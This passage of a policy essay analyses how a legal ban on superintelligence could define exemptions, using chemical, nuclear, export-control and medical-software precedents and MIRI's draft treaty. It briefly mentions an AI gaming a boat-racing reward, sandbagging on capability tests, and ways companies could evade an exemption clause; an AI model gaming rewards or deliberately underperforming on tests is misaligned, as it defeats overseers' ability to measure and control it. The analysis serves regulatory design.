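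A drafter can close that gap by listing secondary purposes. The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which Scher and colleagues quote in their draft treaty, forbids lasers specifically designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". But Scher and colleagues point out that this wording still allows someone to make such a weapon by accident. They therefore add a promise not to engage in activities that "materially advance toward ASI", whatever the purpose of those activities.

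American gun law shows how courts interpret "readily". Federal law treats a gun as a machine gun if someone can readily restore it to automatic fire. In 1973 an appeals court held that a gun met this definition even though restoring it would have taken about eight hours in a properly equipped machine shop. A 2022 federal rule on gun kits lists factors for judging what counts as "readily", including time, expertise, equipment and cost, and the Supreme Court rejected a broad challenge to that rule in 2025. By any of these standards, a user can readily make the coding agent work without approval, since that takes changing one setting, but nobody could readily turn a small distilled model into a frontier model.

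Scher and colleagues had the same difficulty in defining AI chips. Their draft covers chips "designed primarily for AI computations" and hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI. They concede that no clear line separates AI chips from others, and rely instead on the total computing capacity of a group of chips that could train or run AI.

### Exemptions with a record

Other laws permit one use of a dangerous thing while forbidding another. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A factory that makes a lot of ink can therefore store tonnes of thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both ink and mustard gas, but a laboratory cannot justify tonnes of sarin by claiming to test gas masks.

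The Chemical Weapons Convention's wording has worked well for unexpected weapons. Its lists of controlled chemicals omit chlorine because water companies depend on it, but international investigators still treated chlorine as a chemical weapon when they concluded that Syrian forces had dropped it on Douma in 2018. The convention's permitted purposes have caused more trouble. They include law enforcement, and in 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hundreds of people, killing more than 120 hostages. The convention's members decided only in 2021 that law enforcement excludes spraying such drugs into the air.

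A ban on superintelligence could similarly require a model's data and computation to be consistent with its stated purpose. A model that reads mammograms, for example, does not need to be trained on contract law. But the analogy with chemicals fails because chemicals get used up. Thiodiglycol used to make ink cannot also be used to make mustard gas, while a company can use one model for both its stated purpose and a secret one. Chemists also know how much of an ingredient a process needs, but nobody knows how small a model could be and still do a given medical job.

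Nuclear law shows the risk of basing exemptions on purpose. Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, signed in 1968, promises countries without nuclear weapons the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers then hoped to use to dig canals and release natural gas. Nuclear-armed states would provide the explosions, since the treaty forbids other members to make any nuclear explosive. India never joined the treaty, but it had promised Canada to use a Canadian-supplied reactor only for peaceful purposes. In May 1974, India set off a device containing plutonium from that reactor and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion.

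Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their rules. Raja Ramanna, who had led the project, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is not yet in force, would forbid nuclear explosions for any purpose.

The same nuclear explosive can dig a canal or destroy a city, so exempting explosives by purpose also permits the weapon. A frontier model raises the same problem, since the parcel company's chatbot and an agent that attacks computer networks could run on identical copies of the model. The analogy fails for a protein-structure predictor, because a developer can build one that lacks the forbidden abilities. It also understates the difficulty of enforcement, because seismographs around the world can detect a nuclear explosion but a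 training run produces no such signal.

American export control applies special rules to many products "specially designed" for military or other sensitive uses. For decades the regulations largely did not define this phrase, so exporters could not be sure whether it covered an ordinary bolt made for a fighter aircraft. Since 2013, the definition has first included almost any part made for use in a controlled product, then excluded particular groups, such as common screws and parts that the developer also meant for uncontrolled products. To claim some of these exclusions, a company must have documents from the time of development that show what it intended. The Commerce Department publishes an online tool to guide exporters through the definition.

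The requirement for documents written during development would suit AI well, because a company could not invent a medical purpose after training a general model. But copying the release for items developed for general purposes would badly undermine a ban. The regulations release these items on the theory that a part with many uses is unlikely to give a military advantage, whereas broad capability is what supporters of a ban fear in AI.

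The fourth precedent is the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, under which some software that advises doctors is not a medical device and so needs no approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, the software must let the doctor "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the doctor doesn't rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify, which rules out the mammogram reader.

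In 2022 the FDA interpreted the exclusion narrowly. It said that software usually falls outside the exclusion if it gives a single risk score, or if the decision is too urgent for a doctor to review the reasons. Software companies objected, and in January 2026 the FDA relaxed its interpretation. Congress had also allowed the agency, after giving notice and hearing comments, to withdraw the exclusion from software that is reasonably likely to cause serious harm.

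A similar exemption for coding agents would require that a programmer be able to check the reasons for each change. Programmers can't do this when the AI knows more than they do or produces more code than anyone can read. A doctor checking a drug recommendation, by contrast, can look up the drug and has trained for years to judge the answer. The FDA can also safely wait until the first injuries to act, but supporters of a ban on superintelligence think an AI regulator could not.

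### Who has to prove what

All of these wordings leave open whether a system is exempt when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 applications for an exemption, and the evidence is clear for 800 of them. Of the other 200 systems, 10 are dangerous, but nobody can tell which. If the government has to prove danger, all 200 stay legal, including those 10. If the developer has to prove safety, the law bans the 190 harmless systems too. Most general models would be among the unclear cases, because tests cannot prove that a model lacks an ability.

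Legislators can also choose what the parties have to prove. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* criticises proposals that define forbidden AI as whatever could lead to human extinction, because the law has to apply before the harm occurs. It recommends precise thresholds and strict liability for creating a risky situation, regardless of intent. Safety and export laws already impose such liability. The essay also warns that companies would find ways round a ban modelled on the EU AI Act and enforced by fines after the fact.

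MIRI's draft does something similar in Article II(2)(a), which presumes that unauthorised development beyond the limits in Article IV is aimed at superintelligence. The article provides no way to rebut this presumption. A company that trained an illegally large weather model would be presumed to be pursuing superintelligence even if it could prove that it wanted only better forecasts.

The presumption may also apply too widely. Article IV contains the computing thresholds and the rules on approved techniques and inspectors' permission, and the draft doesn't specify which of these count as "limits". On a broad reading, the hospital laboratory would be presumed to be seeking superintelligence if it used an unlisted method in a medium-sized run. Article XII permits sanctions and, as a last resort, military action against attempts to build superintelligence. It requires credible evidence, but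 another government could argue that the presumption counts as such evidence.

National courts might also refuse to apply the presumption in a criminal trial. In Sandstrom v. Montana (1979), the US Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction because the judge had told the jury that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their acts. Prosecutors have to prove intent when it is part of the crime. A legislature could avoid the problem by making it an offence to exceed the limit, regardless of aim. The presumption would then remain only in the treaty, where it would help governments decide whether another state had broken the treaty's terms.

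### Approved techniques and thirty-day changes

MIRI's whitelist of approved techniques also puts the burden on developers. It protects against unforeseen methods better than any list of forbidden ones could.

The draft does not say what a method must satisfy to be added, how long the agency may take to decide, or how a developer can appeal. It also leaves "technique" undefined, though the list's effect depends heavily on how specific each entry is. Approving "transformers" would allow many unlisted improvements, while approving one exact program would require a new entry for every bug fix. Scher and colleagues partly address this by letting the agency approve a set of small changes before a run begins. To get a new method listed, a company would presumably have to explain it to the agency, which must pass on everything it receives to both the United States and China, and some companies would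 rather abandon the method than disclose it.

Article III gives the agency's Director-General the more drastic power to respond to a security risk with thirty-day changes to the computing thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring and the boundaries of restricted research. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes slower routes for other changes: the agency updates most definitions subject to a veto, fundamental changes need an amendment by consensus, and a conference reviews the treaty every three years.

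American export controls show why regulators need to close loopholes quickly. After the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to fall just outside the rules and sold the new versions there. The Commerce Department closed the gap a year later, with a rule that took effect in less than a week. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* quotes the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, promising to control any chip redesigned around a limit "the very next day".

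The objection is that a developer can no longer rely on the law staying the same from one day to the next. Suppose a biology laboratory is two months into an authorised three-month run when the Director-General lowers the threshold. The draft does not specify whether the laboratory must stop, may finish or has already broken the rules. It also does not define "security risk". Article III does not prevent the Director-General from issuing the same order again on the thirty-first day, so a temporary power could be extended indefinitely.

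The power may also be too weak in an emergency. If China and the United States disagree about a new training method, either can let the restriction lapse after thirty days, so a developer can wait it out. A better clause would make the restriction last longer but require the agency to publish its reasons. It would also let anyone who had lawfully started a training run pause it without penalty while the agency reviewed the case.

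No court supervises any of this. Under Article XI, only governments can raise a dispute, and the Executive Council decides it. A government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If a finding of violation requires consensus, as the council's other active decisions do, the United States and China can each block a finding against themselves, but no other member can. A company that disagrees with the agency would have to persuade its own government to complain. Scher and colleagues argue that the arrangement reflects the two countries' power and allows quick decisions. This is a fair defence of the council as a forum for governments, but a laboratory that has lost its permission still needs a way to appeal, which national laws should provide.

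Drafters who want stable rules could put the numbers in the treaty. An earlier MIRI text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves such details to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The draft includes best-guess numbers only to make the proposal more concrete. An agency can change a number faster than governments can amend a treaty, but leaving the numbers to an agency would give signatories less control over what they had agreed to.

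### When a proxy stops tracking its purpose

The Institute for Law and AI calls the underlying problem "governance misspecification", which occurs when a legal rule relies on a proxy that fails to serve the rule's purpose. The proxy may have been a bad choice from the start, or new technology may have made it useless later. The term comes from AI research, where engineers reward something easier to measure when they cannot specify exactly what they want. In 2016, OpenAI researchers rewarded an AI for points in a boat-racing game. Instead of finishing the race, it drove in circles to collect the same bonuses repeatedly.

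One of the institute's cases concerns an exemption in the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American compromise between record companies and makers of recording equipment. The Act let people copy music at home and added a royalty to the price of digital recorders. Congress expected digital tape to become the standard and wrote detailed rules for devices that copy "digital musical recordings", but its definition of that term left out recordings on any object that also stores computer programs, such as a hard drive.

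Digital tape never became popular. The record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, for ignoring the Act. A federal appeals court found that the Rio copied music only from computer hard drives, so the Act did not apply. The judges recognised that any manufacturer could now avoid the Act by passing music through a computer, but they said the text left them no choice. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* concludes that this made the Act obsolete.

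A drafter exempting AI could easily make the same mistake. For example, an exemption for software that does not change its parameters after release would have looked harmless when nearly all risk came from training. If developers later got most of their gains from scaffolds and longer reasoning, the exemption would cover the systems that posed the most risk, and a court might feel bound to apply it.

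The institute also describes a proxy based on computing speed. In 1991 the US government restricted exports of computers faster than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed, and by the end of 2000 officials had raised the limit in six steps to 85,000 million. By then, customers could also link cheap computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, but the government kept using the measure until 2006.

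Those officials had an easier task than an AI regulator would. They were relaxing a rule that had become too strict, which pleased the companies concerned. An AI regulator would have to keep tightening its cap, taking away permissions that companies already use. The industry would benefit from every delay, so it would have a reason to challenge each change in court.

The institute recommends using fewer proxies, updating rules quickly and reviewing them regularly. It also suggests a clause stating the law's purpose and directing judges to interpret every provision in light of it. This might have saved the recording Act, or at least encouraged the judges to look harder for another reading. The article acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence on whether purpose clauses work, and that agencies often treat reviews as a formality.

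Purpose clauses suit licensing better than criminal law. When a criminal statute is ambiguous, American courts tend to favour the defendant, so that people can know what is forbidden. A judge would defeat that aim by imprisoning a developer whose model complied with the law's wording but conflicted with its purpose. The regulator could safely use the clause to decide exemptions, while prosecutors relied on exact thresholds.

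### Red-team findings on "A Narrow Path"

In June 2025, Apart Research, which runs short AI safety research competitions, invited people to find weaknesses in ControlAI's plan, "A Narrow Path". Gideon Daniel Giftson T went through all six of the plan's policies step by step. According to Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, the entry first corrected vague definitions, then concluded that the policies on AI capabilities were not technically sound. The competition's reviewer singled out its point about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

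Giftson proposed a moratorium on general AI until the tools for analysing it catch up, with oversight starting at chip manufacture. Giftson admits in the entry that even this would not guarantee twenty years without superintelligence. The moratorium would replace several disputed tests of what an AI can do with a single test of whether it is general, which has its own problems.

One short competition entry is weak evidence, but others have reached similar conclusions about particular terms. In the online discussion of *A Narrow Path*, the critic of the condition against AI improving AI suggested dropping it and keeping the other three. The plan's drafters instead narrowed it to "found systems". Legal definitions usually grow this way, as each answer to an objection adds a term that needs its own definition. Dropping the condition would be simpler, but the other three would not directly stop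 a tool like AlphaEvolve from speeding up the training of its successors.

### An illustrative exemption clause

The following illustrative clause shows how the parts work together. It assumes a law that forbids general AI above a low level of ability and creates an agency to enforce the ban.

> 1. The prohibition does not apply to an AI system if its operator proves to the Agency that (a) the developer trained it for a task on the Agency's list, using data and computation of a type and amount consistent with that task; and (b) it cannot pass the Agency's test of general ability, and nobody could readily modify it to do so.
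> 2. A system can be "readily" modified if the modification takes less than 1 percent of the computation used to train it.
> 3. If anyone retrains the system or gives it new tools, the exemption is suspended until the Agency has examined the change.
> 4. AI systems that automatically exchange results count as one system, whoever owns them.
> 5. The Agency must decide within 60 days. The operator may appeal to a court. Nobody commits an offence by relying on an exemption before the Agency withdraws it.

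Paragraph 1 puts the burden of proof on the operator and uses the Chemical Weapons Convention's test of type and quantity. The figure in paragraph 2 is based on Davidson and colleagues' finding that improving a finished model usually costs less than 1 percent as much as its original training. Paragraph 3 requires the operator to return after a modification, and paragraph 4 prevents a developer from splitting one general system into several narrow ones. Paragraph 5 adds the deadline and the court that MIRI's draft lacks.

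The protein-structure predictor would qualify easily. The coding agent would fail paragraph 1(b), because the frontier model underneath has general ability.

A company could evade the clause with a patch. Suppose it registers a system for summarising doctors' letters, and justifies training on a large amount of ordinary English because doctors write about every part of their patients' lives. The system does badly on the general test. The company then uses 3 percent of the original computation to train a patch, a small file of changes to the parameters that restores broad ability. Since 3 percent exceeds the 1 percent threshold, the modification isn't "ready" under paragraph 2. But once the patch exists, a customer can load it in seconds, and one who does so on a private computer is unlikely to tell the agency.

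The agency could close this gap by counting only the work that would remain after applying every available patch. An honest company might then suddenly lose its exemption because a stranger had published a patch for its model. Paragraph 5 would protect the company from prosecution for what it had already done, but the company would still lose the product.

The second evasion relies on the word "automatically" in paragraph 4. A company runs four exempt specialist systems that together do the work of a general system. Their results go into a spreadsheet, and an employee presses a button once an hour to send them to the other systems. The systems no longer exchange results automatically, so each keeps its exemption.

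Deleting "automatically" would stop this, but it would also merge systems that have little to do with each other. If a doctor read the result of an AI scan and typed it into a program that checks drug doses, the scanning AI and the dose checker would count as one system. The test could instead be whether the person in between exercises real judgement. Inspectors would then have to distinguish a doctor who thinks about the result from an employee who just presses a button, and people who approve hundreds of requests a day tend to stop thinking about each one.

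The clause would also be unfair to makers of self-driving cars. Suppose a manufacturer discovers that its cars sometimes fail to recognise cyclists at dusk. Its engineers can correct this with a little retraining, but paragraph 3 suspends the exemption as soon as they do. The manufacturer can park the whole fleet for up to 60 days, or keep the faulty version on the road while the agency examines the new one. Either choice is worse than letting it install the correction immediately, and no version of the cars poses a risk of superintelligence.

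Since 2022, American law has let a medical-device manufacturer submit a plan that describes future changes to its software and how it will test them. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Paragraph 3 could allow the same for cars, with a limit on total retraining so that a developer could not turn a driving system into a general one through a long series of approved corrections.
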